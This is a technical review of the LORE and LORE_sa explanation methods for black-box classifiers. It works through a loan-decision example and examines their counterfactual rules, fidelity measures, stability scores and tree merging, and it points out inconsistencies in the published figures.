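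The result is sensible in this case because a person cannot become younger, but the ranking would be the same if both small changes were easy and the large one were impossible. Guidotti and colleagues mention in a footnote that knowledge about the features could refine the measure. Their example is also a 26-year-old, for whom age ≤ 25 is numerically closer than age > 30 but impossible to reach.

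Counting, though, avoids the debatable choices a distance measure requires about how to weigh features against each other, such as how many years of age are equivalent to a given amount of income. People can also check the count by hand.

Methods define the smallest change in different ways. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) distinguishes methods that minimise the number of changed features, those that minimise a distance, and those that look for a set of changes in which every changed feature is needed. In its example, a classifier chooses an outing from the weather and a friend's favourite activity, and picks the beach whenever it is hot. Changing "hot" to "mild" or to "freezing" alters one feature and changes the decision, so both changes are smallest by number of features. If the distance from "hot" to "mild" is shorter than the distance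 from "hot" to "freezing", only the change to "mild" is smallest by distance.

The third definition would add q₃ as a rule for the 22-year-old applicant, because turning 26 and buying a car would together get him the loan, but neither would alone. It would not add q₄, because the higher income is enough without the higher age. LORE discards both paths for having two violations, even though he could meet the conditions of q₃ in four years and can never meet those of q₂.

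The number of rules in a tie depends on how the tree happens to divide up the applicants. A tree that tests income ≤ 1500 first can make exactly the same decisions as the one above. Its paths to "grant" could include these two:

- {age ≤ 25, sex = male, 900 < income ≤ 1500}
- {age > 17, income > 1500}

The applicant violates one condition on each path, so LORE would return two income rules instead of one, along with the rule about sex. Someone who saw only the first income rule might conclude that an income of 1,600 was too high. Tree-learning programs choose each split by how well it separates the sample, so a slightly different Z can produce a tree with a different layout. LORE_sa merges several trees partly to reduce this effect.

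The minimum itself does not depend on the layout. Suppose the tree predicts "grant" after k of the applicant's features are changed. He now follows a path to "grant", and any conditions on it that he originally violated concern the changed features, so the count for that path is at most k. Because LORE examines every path to another class, it finds the smallest number of feature changes that would alter the local tree's prediction.

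### Conditions that the conclusion does not need

A factual rule can be longer than necessary. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, illustrate this with a textbook tree that predicts whether someone will read a post:

```
length?
├─ long: skip
└─ short: thread?
    ├─ new: read
    └─ follow-up: author?
        ├─ known: read
        └─ unknown: skip
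```

For a short follow-up by a known author, the path gives the rule {length = short, thread = follow-up, author = known} → read. The condition on the thread is unnecessary, because the tree also predicts "read" for a short post by a known author in a new thread. It is in the rule only because the tree tests the thread before the author.

Izza and colleagues call a set of features an abductive explanation if fixing them at the instance's values guarantees the class, whatever values the other features take, and no feature can be dropped without losing that guarantee. In the example, this set is length and author. They prove that a path can be arbitrarily longer than such an explanation, even in the smallest tree that represents a given function. They also found redundant conditions in trees from many learning programs and in trees printed in textbooks. These were ordinary decision trees,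 not local surrogates, so the results do not show how often LORE's rules contain redundant conditions.

Removing the redundant conditions takes little computation. One can leave out each condition in turn and check whether any path to a different class is compatible with the remaining conditions. If none is, the condition can be dropped permanently. LORE's extraction has no such step and copies the whole path into the rule. LORE_sa prunes nodes whose leaves all carry the same class, but that would not remove the test on the thread, which has both "read" and "skip" below it.

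An unnecessary condition can mislead readers as well as make a rule tedious to read. If a rule about a defendant includes race, the condition may be there only because of where the tree tests race, but a reader will naturally assume that race contributed to the score. The counterfactual rules can help show whether the condition is needed. In the COMPAS example from 2019, one of them changes only the race and reaches a different class, so the condition is needed, at least in the local tree.

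The loan applicant's factual rule has no spare conditions, but there is another reason for the refusal that is just as good:

{sex = male, income ≤ 900, car = no} → deny

The tree predicts refusal for every man who meets these conditions, at any age. LORE cannot return this rule because no single path consists of these tests.

A result that Izza and colleagues build on connects the two reasons to the counterfactuals. A set of changes is minimal if none of the changes can be left out. Every abductive explanation contains at least one feature from each minimal set, and no feature that is not needed for this. For the applicant, the minimal sets are {income}, {sex} and {age, car}. Choosing one feature from each gives {income, sex, age} or {income, sex, car}, the features in the two reasons above.

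Age therefore appears in the factual rule because of the combined change of age and car. LORE leaves this change out of Φ because it has two violations. The two counterfactual rules it returns account for the conditions on income and sex, but they don't show why age matters.

### Asking about one particular alternative

LORE's counterfactual rules can lead to any class other than the current one. If a bank can only grant or deny a loan, there is only one such class, but with three or more classes there are several. For a defendant whom a neural network rated as high risk, LORE_sa returned some rules that led to low risk and others to medium risk.

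People who ask why something happened often have a particular alternative in mind. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of social science research on explanation, reports that most authors in the area hold that anyone who asks a why-question is asking why one thing happened (the fact) rather than another (the foil), even if they leave the foil unstated.

*Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees* (van der Waa, Robeer and colleagues, 2018) builds the tree around this contrast. The user names the foil, or the method takes the black box's second most likely class. The method then generates inputs near x or samples them from existing data, and gives more weight to those most similar to x. It trains a tree on these inputs to separate the foil from all other classes combined. Next, it finds the leaf that x reaches and the foil leaf with the fewest decision nodes between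 the two. It removes the tests that both paths share and merges the remaining conditions on the foil's path by feature.

In the loan tree, only the income test lies between the applicant's leaf and the end of q₁, while three tests (income, sex and age ≤ 17) separate his leaf from the end of q₂. This search would therefore return only the income rule, whereas LORE returns both rules because each has one condition that he violates. The measure used by van der Waa and colleagues thus favours features that the tree tests late, and a single change near the root can count as distant.

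They also point out that the closest leaf may cover very few inputs or classify many of them wrongly. They suggest weighting the steps through the tree by accuracy, so that the search can choose a longer but more reliable explanation. The same criticism applies to LORE, which ranks leaves by how many of their conditions the applicant violates, regardless of whether three neighbours or three hundred reach them.

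Van der Waa and colleagues tested foil trees on three small data sets (iris flowers, diabetes and heart disease), with a random forest, logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network as black boxes. The explanations averaged 1.33 conditions, for data with between 4 and 13 features. The trees agreed with the black boxes with an average F1 score of 0.93 on separate test data. For three of the four black boxes on the diabetes data, explanations averaged less than one condition because the method sometimes found no difference between fact and foil and so gave no conditions. The study did not test the explanations on users.

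With foil trees, answering "why A and not B?" requires a tree trained to recognise B, and answering "why B and not A?" requires another trained to recognise A, so the two answers may not match. LIMEtree, which Kacper Sokol and Peter Flach introduced in 2020, avoids this by fitting a single tree to the black box's probabilities for several classes at once. Each leaf holds an estimated probability for each class, and the explanations for all the classes come from the same splits. A leaf with 0.55 for "deny" and 0.45 for "grant" would also show the applicant that the decision was close. LORE's tree is fitted only to the black box's labels, so its factual rule looks the same whether the bank's classifier was nearly certain or almost undecided.

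## How closely does the local tree match the black box?

A rule from the local tree explains the bank's decision only if the tree and the bank's classifier agree. In 2018, Guidotti and colleagues measured this agreement on the whole synthetic neighbourhood Z, on the part of Z that the factual rule covers, and on the instance x.

### Three measures of agreement

Suppose LORE generates 1,000 neighbours of the clerk, and the tree gives the same answer as the bank's classifier for 980 of them. The tree's fidelity on the neighbourhood is then 0.98. If the factual rule covers 300 of the neighbours and the classifier refuses 285 of these, the rule matches the classifier on 95% of the neighbours it covers. The hit depends only on whether the tree and the classifier agree about the clerk. The hit rate is the average hit over many instances.

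Fidelity on the neighbourhood shows whether a small tree can reproduce the classifier's answers on the generated inputs, but it can hide errors in the clerk's own leaf, which matters most to the clerk. In this example, that leaf contains 15 of the 20 disagreements. Fidelity on the covered inputs would reveal them, but it ignores the other leaves, which supply the counterfactual rules. The hit has the advantage of being measured on a real case, but it is easy to get right. Even a tree that explains nothing, with a single leaf marked "deny", scores a hit for every refused applicant.

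None of these measures shows whether the black box is right. In experiments by Guidotti and colleagues (2022), the black boxes for one of the wine data sets were correct on only 41% of the cases to be explained, and a tree with perfect fidelity would repeat all their mistakes.

The 2018 preprint reports both kinds of fidelity as F1 scores. For a chosen class, F1 is 2A / (2A + D), where A is the number of inputs that the tree and the black box both put in that class, and D is the number of inputs on which they disagree. The score depends on how common the class is.

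### One tree for everyone or one for each person

Guidotti and colleagues first tested whether local trees were better than a single global tree. They trained support vector machines, random forests and neural networks on 80% of the Adult, COMPAS and German data, mostly with the default settings of the scikit-learn software library. They then explained the models' decisions on the other 20%, both with a local tree for each case and with one global tree fitted to all the test cases.

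| Data set | Tree | Hit rate | Fidelity on Z | Fidelity on covered inputs | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | LORE | 0.912 | 0.959 | 0.892 | 4.2 |
| Adult | Global | 0.901 | 0.750 | 0.873 | 12 |
| COMPAS | LORE | 0.942 | 0.992 | 0.937 | 4.7 |
| COMPAS | Global | 0.902 | 0.935 | 0.857 | 12 |
| German | LORE | 0.925 | 0.988 | 0.920 | 5.0 |
| German | Global | 0.880 | 0.571 | 0.824 | 6 |

The largest differences are in fidelity on Z, but they are partly an effect of the F1 score. For the global tree, Z is the test set, so its hit rate and fidelity describe the same people, yet on German they are 0.880 and 0.571. These scores would result if the tree and the black box agreed on 176 of the 200 test borrowers and both called 16 of these "bad". The hit rate would be 176/200 = 0.88, and F1 for the class "bad" would be 32/(32 + 24) = 0.571. In a balanced neighbourhood of 1,000 inputs with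 the same rate of disagreement, they would agree on 440 inputs in each class, and F1 would be 880/(880 + 120) = 0.88. LORE's neighbourhoods are roughly balanced and the test set probably is not, so the global tree can score much lower for the same share of disagreements.

LORE leads by only 0.011 to 0.045 on hit rate, which is a fairer comparison. The global tree has an advantage here because its training data include x, whereas LORE's fitness functions keep copies of x out of the neighbourhood. LORE's trees are also less than half as deep on Adult and COMPAS, which makes their rules easier to read. Local trees therefore do better overall, though by less than the fidelity column suggests.

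LORE performs less evenly on the covered inputs than its averages suggest. On Adult the mean is 0.892 and the standard deviation is 0.29. Scores between 0 and 1 with this mean can have a standard deviation of at most 0.31, which occurs only if every score is 0 or 1. Most people must therefore have received a rule that scored close to 1, and about one in ten a rule that scored close to 0. COMPAS and German show the same pattern. The low scores are about as frequent as the misses on x itself, so they may belong to the same people, but the preprint does not report whether they do.

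### LORE against LIME

Guidotti and colleagues also compared LORE's hit rates with LIME's. They ran LIME with two to ten features and kept its best score. Each cell gives LORE's hit rate first and LIME's second.

| Black box | German | COMPAS | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.925 / 0.880 | 0.941 / 0.826 | 0.901 / 0.824 |
| Neural network | 0.980 / 1.000 | 0.987 / 0.902 | 0.918 / 0.998 |
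| Support vector machine | 1.000 / 0.966 | 0.997 / 0.900 | 0.985 / 0.987 |

LORE is ahead in six of the nine cells, and its average is 0.959 against LIME's 0.920. LIME is ahead with the neural network on German and Adult, and very narrowly with the support vector machine on Adult. The difference on German is only four of the 200 test borrowers. On Adult, LIME's lead with the neural network is about 780 of nearly 9,800 test cases, which is too many to be chance. The preprint describes LORE's scores as close to 1 even where it scores lower than LIME, which is generous for a score of 0.918.

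Both methods have their lowest hit rates on random forests in all three data sets. A forest of 100 trees can have a boundary with many small steps, and neither a linear model nor a short tree is likely to follow all of them. Rates close to 1 are harder to interpret because almost any surrogate will score well if the black box puts nearly everyone in the same class. The preprint does not report how often each black box returned each class.

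LORE's results also differ between the two experiments. Its hit rates in this table, averaged over the three black boxes, are 0.968 on German, 0.975 on COMPAS and 0.935 on Adult. In the comparison with the global tree they were 0.925, 0.942 and 0.912, supposedly for the same black boxes and data. The preprint does not explain the difference, which is about as large as LORE's lead over the global tree.

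The preprint reports higher and less variable fidelity scores for LORE than for LIME and attributes this to the genetic algorithm that generates LORE's neighbours. In a plot for one instance, these neighbours form a dense group, while LIME's are far apart, with few near x. But this also means the two methods are scored on different inputs.

### The 2022 results on ten data sets

Guidotti and colleagues tested LORE_sa on ten tabular data sets, ranging from 150 iris flowers to 150,000 bank records. They added a deep neural network to the three earlier types of black box and tuned each one. Fidelity here is the share of instances in Z on which the surrogate and the black box agree.

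| Method | What it produces | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| LORE | Rules from one local tree | 0.996 |
| LORE_sa | Rules from five merged trees | 0.992 |
| MAPLE | Linear model, with features chosen by a random forest | 0.949 |
| Anchors | One rule | 0.912 |
| LIME | Linear model | 0.904 |
| BRL | List of rules | 0.869 |

SHAP has no score in this comparison. LORE_sa does not improve on LORE's fidelity, which was already close to the maximum. A variant that trains one final tree on all five neighbourhoods, instead of merging five trees, reached a fidelity of 0.999, so the reasons to merge are stability and simpler rules. The hit score, which records whether the tree and the black box agree on x, is no longer useful for comparing LORE_sa with other methods, because LORE_sa starts again whenever the two disagree. This happened in 0.4% of cases.

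The figures for the other methods are not quite comparable. Anchors has a mean of 0.912 and a standard deviation of 0.21 for both fidelity and precision, so its fidelity score is apparently the precision of its rule. An anchor makes no prediction for inputs that don't meet its conditions, whereas LORE's tree has to classify all of Z. MAPLE and BRL do not use a neighbourhood, and the paper does not explain which inputs their scores come from.

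The rule precision reported for LORE_sa is hard to reconcile with the tree's fidelity. The paper reports that its factual rules have an average coverage of 0.742 and an average precision of 0.772 on the neighbourhood. Each rule is a path in the tree, so every error it makes on the neighbourhood is also an error of the tree. Even if the rules with the widest coverage were always the most precise, the reported means and standard deviations imply that the rules get at least a tenth of the neighbourhood wrong, while the tree is supposed to be wrong on less than 1%. These numbers can't all describe the same trees on the same inputs. In the same paper's comparison of genetic and random neighbourhoods, LORE_sa's rules have a precision between 0.96 and 1.00 on Adult, COMPAS and German, which fits the tree's fidelity much better.

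### The problem with testing on generated inputs

The main objection to these fidelity scores is that each method is tested on inputs from its own generator. A high score may therefore reflect easy inputs and may not hold for real people who resemble x.

Suppose a bank grants a loan to anyone with an income above 900 and ignores everything else. An explainer generates 500 refused neighbours of the clerk with incomes between 700 and 850, and 500 accepted ones with incomes between 1,150 and 1,300. Its tree puts the threshold halfway between the two groups, at 1,000. The tree agrees with the bank on the clerk and every neighbour, so all three measures of agreement are perfect.

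Ten real applicants similar to the clerk have incomes of 740, 780, 820, 860, 890, 920, 950, 980, 1,020 and 1,060. The bank accepts the last five. The tree would deny three of those five (920, 950 and 980), so it matches the bank's decision for seven of the ten applicants. Its factual rule, {income ≤ 1,000} → deny, covers eight applicants and matches the bank's decision for five of them.

Another explainer spreads its 1,000 neighbours evenly between 600 and 1,200 and fits a rougher rule with a threshold of 930. The rule is wrong for incomes between 900 and 930, a range that contains 5% of these neighbours and one of the ten applicants.

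| Sample and threshold | Fidelity on its own neighbours | Agreement on the ten applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate groups, threshold 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Even spread, threshold 930 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The explainer with the higher fidelity gives the worse explanation. A gap like that between 850 and 1,150 could well occur with LORE_sa, because its fitness function can give higher scores to confident acceptances far beyond the decision boundary. Testing on 200 held-out neighbours would not reveal the error, because they would come from the same two groups.

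Testing LORE's tree on its training inputs is probably the smaller problem, because a tree about five levels deep has little capacity to memorise 1,000 inputs. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) similarly found that the error of linear surrogates on the sample was a reliable guide to how well they generalised, and that LIME kept its lead in fidelity on new inputs.

Low fidelity on generated inputs shows that a tree is a poor explanation, because the labels in Z are the black box's real answers, but high fidelity is only weak evidence of a good one. The hit rate avoids this problem because every method classifies the same real cases, and LORE's lead on it is much smaller. In the 2018 comparison, LORE missed on 4% of instances and LIME on 8%. In the 2022 fidelity scores, LORE disagreed with the black box on 0.4% of inputs and LIME on 9.6%. The data sets and black boxes differ, but the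 contrast suggests that much of the difference in fidelity comes from the neighbourhoods.

A better test would use the same inputs for every method, as Laugel and colleagues did when they scored linear surrogates in a ball of fixed size around x. Researchers must then choose the ball's size, and the usual definitions don't help much. *ABLE* (2025), which presents another method for building local models, requires accuracy in the "immediate vicinity" of the instance, a phrase that doesn't specify a size.

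*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) defines a local explanation as a region around x paired with a simple classifier that is meant to hold inside it. The quality of the explanation depends on the model and the distribution of the data. LIME and Anchors fit this definition, as does LORE's factual rule, where the premise defines the region and the classifier always predicts one class. In the example above, the region is all incomes up to 1,000 and the agreement on real applicants is 5/8, or about 0.63. In practice, it is difficult to find enough cases to estimate this agreement precisely. A rule that covers 5% of German's 200 test borrowers, for example, applies to only ten people.

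### Tests in which the right answer is known

In *Evaluating local explanation methods on ground truth*, Guidotti (2021) generated artificial classifiers whose reason for every decision is known, treated them as black boxes, and compared each explanation with the true reason.

*The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) distinguishes between tests that take the true explanation from the process that generated the data and tests that take it from an interpretable model. In the first kind, a neural network trained on the data may have learned something other than the intended rule. An explainer that describes the network correctly then gets a low score for the network's mistake. Guidotti avoids this problem by taking the true explanation from the classifier being explained.

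Guidotti and colleagues applied the method to LORE_sa in 2022. They created 1,400 artificial data sets of 10,000 instances each, with 2 to 128 features, some informative and the rest random noise. They used half of the data sets to build rule-based classifiers and half to build linear ones. For a rule-based classifier, the true reason is the rule that x satisfies. For a linear one, it is the gradient (the direction of steepest change) at the part of the decision boundary closest to x.

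The score is again an F1, computed on the features that an explanation names. If the true rule uses income and job, and the explanation uses income, job and age, two of the explanation's three features are correct, so its precision is 2/3. Its recall is 1 because it includes both features of the true rule. The F1 is then 0.8.

LORE_sa scored higher than every other explainer on data with up to 16 features. With more features, it was about level with LIME and SHAP on the rule-based classifiers and slightly behind them on the linear ones. Seven of the ten tabular data sets in the same paper have 16 features or fewer, so LORE_sa did best on problems of the size that the paper mostly covers.

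These results are better evidence than the fidelity scores, because the scoring doesn't use LORE_sa's own neighbourhood. But the score measures only whether an explainer finds the right features, and ignores the rule's thresholds and directions. In the constructed loan example, the faulty rule {income ≤ 1,000} → deny would get a perfect score because it names income, the only feature the bank uses.

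The scoring also suits some methods better than others. Any feature with a non-zero weight counts as part of the explanation, so a linear method loses precision for including a feature even if it gives that feature almost no weight. Guidotti and colleagues describe this as a simplification that makes different kinds of explanation comparable. The rule-based classifiers come from decision trees, and LORE_sa's surrogate is also a decision tree. The classifiers' rules may contain conditions that the conclusion does not need, as Izza and colleagues showed for trees in general. An explanation that correctly omits such a condition would score lower.

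### Comparisons by other researchers

Bobek and Nalepa call their evaluation of LUX the first comprehensive comparison of local rule-based explainers. They define an explanation as faithful if it gives the same prediction for the instance as the original model, which is the same as a hit. LUX's lead over LORE in their results is useful outside evidence, but some of the criteria favour LUX, their own method. These criteria include representativeness, where LUX benefits from using real cases, and consistency with SHAP, which LUX relies on and LORE does not.

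In Bobek and Nalepa's plots of a slanted straight boundary, LORE, EXPLAN and Anchors all used more conditions than the boundary seemed to need. Higher fidelity would make their rules even longer.

*Beyond Attribution* (2024), which introduces a way to build explanations from concepts instead of single features, measures the fidelity of LORE and Anchors by the coverage and precision of their rules, following the original papers. For LIME and SHAP, it uses deletion experiments, which remove features from the input and check whether the prediction changes. Readers can use these scores to compare an explainer with its concept-based version, which shares the same neighbourhood, but not to tell whether LORE is more faithful than LIME.

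This lack of a common measure is typical of the field. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations, sorted their measures into 41 groups, and found no consensus on which to use. Its scheme includes fidelity as one of seven qualities and separates it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to people. When an explanation looks odd, a reader can't tell whether the explainer has failed or the model relies on something strange. If LORE's rule for the clerk mentioned an irrelevant feature, the bank could find out which was true only by querying the classifier further.

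Changing the measure can also reverse a ranking. In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, LIME had the best fidelity but did worse than two competing linear methods on another measure, called relevance. This held on every data set and for every permitted number of features. On a set of Californian house prices, LIME's error was about 1.3 times theirs.

LIME is no longer the strongest linear method to compare with. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) tested LIME, a variant called LEMON and a new method called HF-LIME on three kinds of black box, including random forests and neural networks. All three methods used the same neighbourhood width setting. HF-LIME had significantly lower error than the other two on every data set, and its error varied less. LORE beat the original LIME in 2018 and 2022, but those results do not show that it would beat these later versions.

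## Do repeated runs and similar inputs get the same explanation?

LORE generates its neighbours partly at random, so a clerk who asks twice why the bank refused the loan may get two different rules, even though the clerk's data and the bank's classifier have not changed. A colleague with nearly identical data may also get a very different rule. Guidotti and colleagues measured both problems in 2022 and designed LORE_sa to reduce them.

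### Two measures of instability

Both measures represent an explanation as a list of zeros and ones, e, with a 1 for each feature in the rule's premise. If the features are age, job, income and car, the clerk's factual rule {age ≤ 25, job = clerk, income ≤ 900} becomes (1, 1, 1, 0).

Same-instance instability is the amount by which the explanation changes when the method runs again on the same instance. Guidotti and colleagues run it five times and take the largest distance between any two of the explanations:

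instability_si(x) = max ‖eᵢ − eⱼ‖₂, over all pairs of the five explanations of x

The symbol ‖…‖₂ stands for Euclidean distance. If another run gives the rule {income ≤ 900, car = no}, its list is (0, 0, 1, 1), which differs from the clerk's first list in three places, so the distance is √3 ≈ 1.73.

Instability between neighbours compares x with the five real instances closest to it, and divides the difference between the explanations by the distance between the instances:

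instability(x) = max ‖eᵢ − e‖₂ / ‖xᵢ − x‖₂, over the five instances xᵢ closest to x

A high value means that two similar people got very different explanations, which is not always a fault. For example, two clerks aged 25 and 26 each have an income of 800 and no car. In the loan tree, the younger clerk's rule tests age, job and income, and the older clerk's tests age, income and car. The rules differ on two features, job and car, so the distance between them is √2 ≈ 1.41. If the one-year age difference counts as a distance of 0.02, the ratio is about 71, even though both rules come from the same tree and describe it correctly. A black box's decisions on similar people can have different reasons, but when two runs on the same person disagree, the difference can only come from the explainer.

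An explainer that gave income as the explanation for every instance would score 0, the best possible score, on both measures. Guidotti and colleagues accept that low instability can indicate that the surrogate is too simple, but argue that local methods with random components are unlikely to give different instances the same explanation.

The measures also ignore thresholds. The rules {income ≤ 900} → deny and {income ≤ 1,100} → deny produce the same list of features, so a method that alternated between them would count as perfectly stable, even though the difference would matter a great deal to the clerk. The measures seem to ignore counterfactual rules too, since the list records only the features in the premise of the factual rule.

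Bobek and Nalepa's measure of agreement between two rules would detect a shift in the threshold. It uses both the features the rules share and the overlap between the sets of cases they cover. The overlap is calculated with the Jaccard index, which is the number of cases covered by both rules divided by the number covered by at least one. Suppose ten applicants have incomes between 740 and 1,060, and five of them earn 900 or less. The rule with the threshold of 900 covers those five and the rule with the threshold of 1,100 covers all ten, so the index is 5/10 = 0.5. Bobek and Nalepa use this measure to compare different explainers, but it would work equally well for two runs of the same explainer.

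Researchers use different names for the two problems. Dembinsky and colleagues use "continuity" for similar inputs and "consistency" for repeated runs. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026), which fits trees as surrogates inside LIME, uses "regularity" for similar inputs and "stability" for repeated runs. Guidotti and colleagues use "stability" mainly for similar inputs, so a claim that a method is stable can refer to either property. Repeated runs have also received less attention. Only two of Dembinsky and colleagues' 41 groups of measures directly address consistency.

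### Why the rules change

Mutation and crossover in LORE's genetic algorithm are random, so every run produces a different set of synthetic neighbours, Z. Small differences between two samples can produce very different trees because tree-learning algorithms are greedy: they never revise a split once they have made it.

Suppose that splitting the clerk's 1,000 neighbours by income puts 100 of them on the wrong side, and splitting them by age puts 104 on the wrong side, so the tree splits on income first. In a second sample, the errors are 103 for income and 101 for age, so the tree splits on age first. The error counts barely differ between the samples, but every later node now receives a different group of neighbours and may choose a different feature, so a few neighbours can change the clerk's rule completely.

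Both trees may still imitate the bank's classifier equally well. In LORE_sa's loan example, the refusal of a 22-year-old man has two equally good explanations, one that includes his age and one that includes his lack of a car, and the method could return either depending on the tree's layout. Bobek and Nalepa call such variation between runs the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. They show five explanations of one instance that differ from run to run, although all were produced from the same data. Two conflicting rules can both be true, but an applicant who receives only one cannot tell that the other exists.

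### How LORE_sa merges several trees

LORE_sa borrows from bagging, a standard way to make decision trees less sensitive to their training data. Bagging trains many trees on different samples and lets them vote on each prediction. Guidotti and colleagues sum up the statistical principle as "averages vary less". A vote leaves no single path to read a rule from, however, so LORE_sa has to turn the trees into one. It proceeds as follows:

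1. Generate five separate neighbourhoods of x, with 1,000 inputs in each.
2. Label them with the black box and fit a CART tree to each.
3. Merge the five trees into one local tree.
4. Prune the local tree by removing any node whose leaves all carry the same class.
5. Check that the local tree and the black box agree on x, and start again if they do not.

The merging procedure, which Fan and colleagues published in 2020, works through the input space region by region. It takes a condition, such as income ≤ 900, and keeps only the parts of each tree that an input meeting the condition can reach. It then adds conditions until only one leaf of each tree remains, and gives the region the class that the trees together assign to it.

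Take three trees with one split each, which deny loans at or below incomes of 900, 950 and 1,100. Their thresholds divide incomes into four regions:

| Income | Tree 1 (900) | Tree 2 (950) | Tree 3 (1,100) | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 900 | deny | deny | deny | deny |
| Above 900, up to 950 | grant | deny | deny | deny |
| Above 950, up to 1,100 | grant | grant | deny | grant |
| Above 1,100 | grant | grant | grant | grant |

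Joining adjacent regions with the same class leaves a single split at 950, with "deny" below it and "grant" above. This split is the median of the three thresholds, which is why merging improves stability. If the third tree had its threshold at 2,000, the merged tree would still split at 950, whereas the mean of the thresholds would rise from 983 to 1,283. If a second run produces thresholds of 880, 940 and 1,000, the merged threshold is 940. Across the two runs, the single trees' thresholds range from 880 to 1,100, but the merged thresholds differ by only 10.

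The merge is lossless in the sense that the merged tree gives every input the class that the original trees vote for. That class can still differ from the black box's, because if most of the original trees are wrong about an applicant, the merged tree is wrong too.

Merging helps less when the trees use different features. Suppose one tree predicts "deny" for incomes up to 900, another for applicants without a car, and a third for applicants aged 25 or under. The majority vote is "deny" whenever at least two of these conditions hold, and the clerk meets all three. If the merged tree tests income and then the car, the first two votes already form a majority, so pruning removes the test on age and the rule becomes {income ≤ 900, car = no} → deny. If it tested age and income first, the rule would contain those two conditions instead. The class no longer depends on which single tree LORE built,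 but the stated reason still depends on the order of tests in the merged tree.

### How much the stability improved

Guidotti and colleagues measured instability on the same ten tabular data sets and four kinds of black box they used to measure fidelity. In the variant without merging, each of the five trees relabels its own neighbourhood, and a final tree then learns from all five relabelled neighbourhoods. Lower scores are better in both columns.

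| Method | Same-instance instability | Instability between neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| LORE | 0.259 | 0.123 |
| LORE_sa | 0.107 | 0.073 |
| LORE_sa without merging | 0.107 | 0.083 |
| LIME | 0.159 | 0.787 |
| SHAP | 0.017 | 0.608 |
| MAPLE | not applicable | 0.651 |
| BRL | not applicable | 0.889 |

MAPLE and BRL are deterministic, so repeated runs give the same result. Scores cannot be compared between the two columns because their scales differ.

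LORE_sa cuts LORE's same-instance instability by 59% and its instability between neighbours by 41%. Its factual rules are also about a fifth shorter, averaging 4.0 conditions instead of 4.9, so fewer features can change. The shorter rules probably account for some of the improvement, but not for reductions this large.

The merge contributes little to stability. Removing it leaves same-instance instability unchanged to three decimal places and raises instability between neighbours by only 0.010, with standard deviations of 0.07 and 0.08. Guidotti and colleagues cite these results as evidence that the merge is important for stability, which seems too strong. Most of the gain must come from the changes that both versions share, above all the use of five neighbourhoods.

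The genetic algorithm does not seem to cause the instability either. When Guidotti and colleagues replaced LORE_sa's genetic neighbourhoods with random ones, instability between neighbours stayed at 0.19 on COMPAS and rose from 0.35 to 0.40 on Adult. The only large change was on the German data, where it rose from 0.80 to 1.26.

Guidotti and colleagues varied the number of trees in LORE_sa, found a local minimum of instability at five, and made that the default. This suggests that averaging is not the only influence on stability, because averaging alone should make explanations steadier as trees are added. LORE_sa's scores may be slightly flattering, because five trees was chosen using one of the measures on which the paper then compares the methods.

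SHAP's very low score for repeated runs also depends on the background data against which it measures each feature's contribution. Guidotti and colleagues used a single background case, the most central instance of the training set. They point out that this limits the random variation between runs, and that other background cases could lead to other explanations. SHAP users who keep the same background case will get nearly the same explanation each time, even if that case is a poor choice.

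### Wider rules with more errors

The stability of LORE_sa appears to come at a price. Its rules apply to more of the neighbourhood than LORE's, but they are wrong more often:

| Method | Coverage | Precision | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| LORE | 0.492 | 0.993 | 0.657 |
| LORE_sa | 0.742 | 0.772 | 0.694 |
| LORE_sa without merging | 0.485 | 0.998 | 0.615 |

Guidotti and colleagues prefer LORE_sa because it has the highest harmonic mean of coverage and precision, an average that is high only if both are. They describe its wider rules as a benefit of less overfitting.

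This is doubtful, because about half of each neighbourhood is supposed to belong to a different class from x. A coverage of 0.492 at a precision of 0.993 means that LORE's average rule already covers nearly all the neighbours it could correctly cover in a balanced sample. Most of what a wider rule adds will then be mistakes. Out of 1,000 neighbours, LORE's average rule covers 492 and is wrong about 3 of them, while LORE_sa's covers 742 and is wrong about 169. LORE_sa's rule covers 250 more neighbours, and about 166 of these, or two thirds, belong to another class. (These counts multiply average coverage by average precision, so they are only approximate.)

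The harmonic mean weights coverage and precision equally, but a refused applicant has little use for a rule that also describes many people whom the bank accepted. For the applicant, the version without merging looks better. It is as precise as the original LORE and almost as stable as LORE_sa, although its rules are longer, averaging 5.1 conditions. Merging makes more sense for someone who wants a short, rough description of how the classifier behaves around x.

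However, the precision of 0.772 is inconsistent with LORE_sa's near-perfect fidelity. Merging should not cause such a loss, because a lossless merge preserves the votes of the five trees and pruning only removes tests that do not affect the class. The figure may therefore come from an error or a different way of calculating precision.

LORE_sa also takes longer. Averaged over all data sets and black boxes, one explanation took 316 seconds with merging and 285 seconds without, so merging accounts for about a tenth of the time. Five minutes is acceptable for a bank investigating a complaint, but too long for an explanation that must appear on a customer's screen with the decision.

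### Figures that do not agree

The discussion of stability by Guidotti and colleagues (2022) is hard to reconcile with their table. They write that only SHAP and MAPLE are more stable than LORE_sa, but in the table SHAP is ahead only for repeated runs, where MAPLE has no score. Between neighbours, both are more than eight times as unstable as LORE_sa. The statement makes sense if it refers to repeated runs and counts MAPLE as perfectly stable because it is deterministic. This reading would also explain why the paper calls BRL one of the most stable methods, although BRL has the worst score between neighbours. But then the paper should have listed BRL with SHAP and MAPLE.

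The appendix is harder to reconcile with the main results. It gives LORE_sa an instability between neighbours of 0.19 on COMPAS, 0.35 on Adult and 0.80 on German, compared with 0.073 in the aggregate table. Seven other data sets also enter the aggregate, and on one of them, FICO, the score is 0.07, so differences between data sets might explain part of the gap. The scores by black box leave less room for this:

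| Black box | Instability between neighbours | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep neural network | 0.12 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Support vector machine | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.99 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.98 |
| Neural network | 0.84 | 0.32 | 0.99 |

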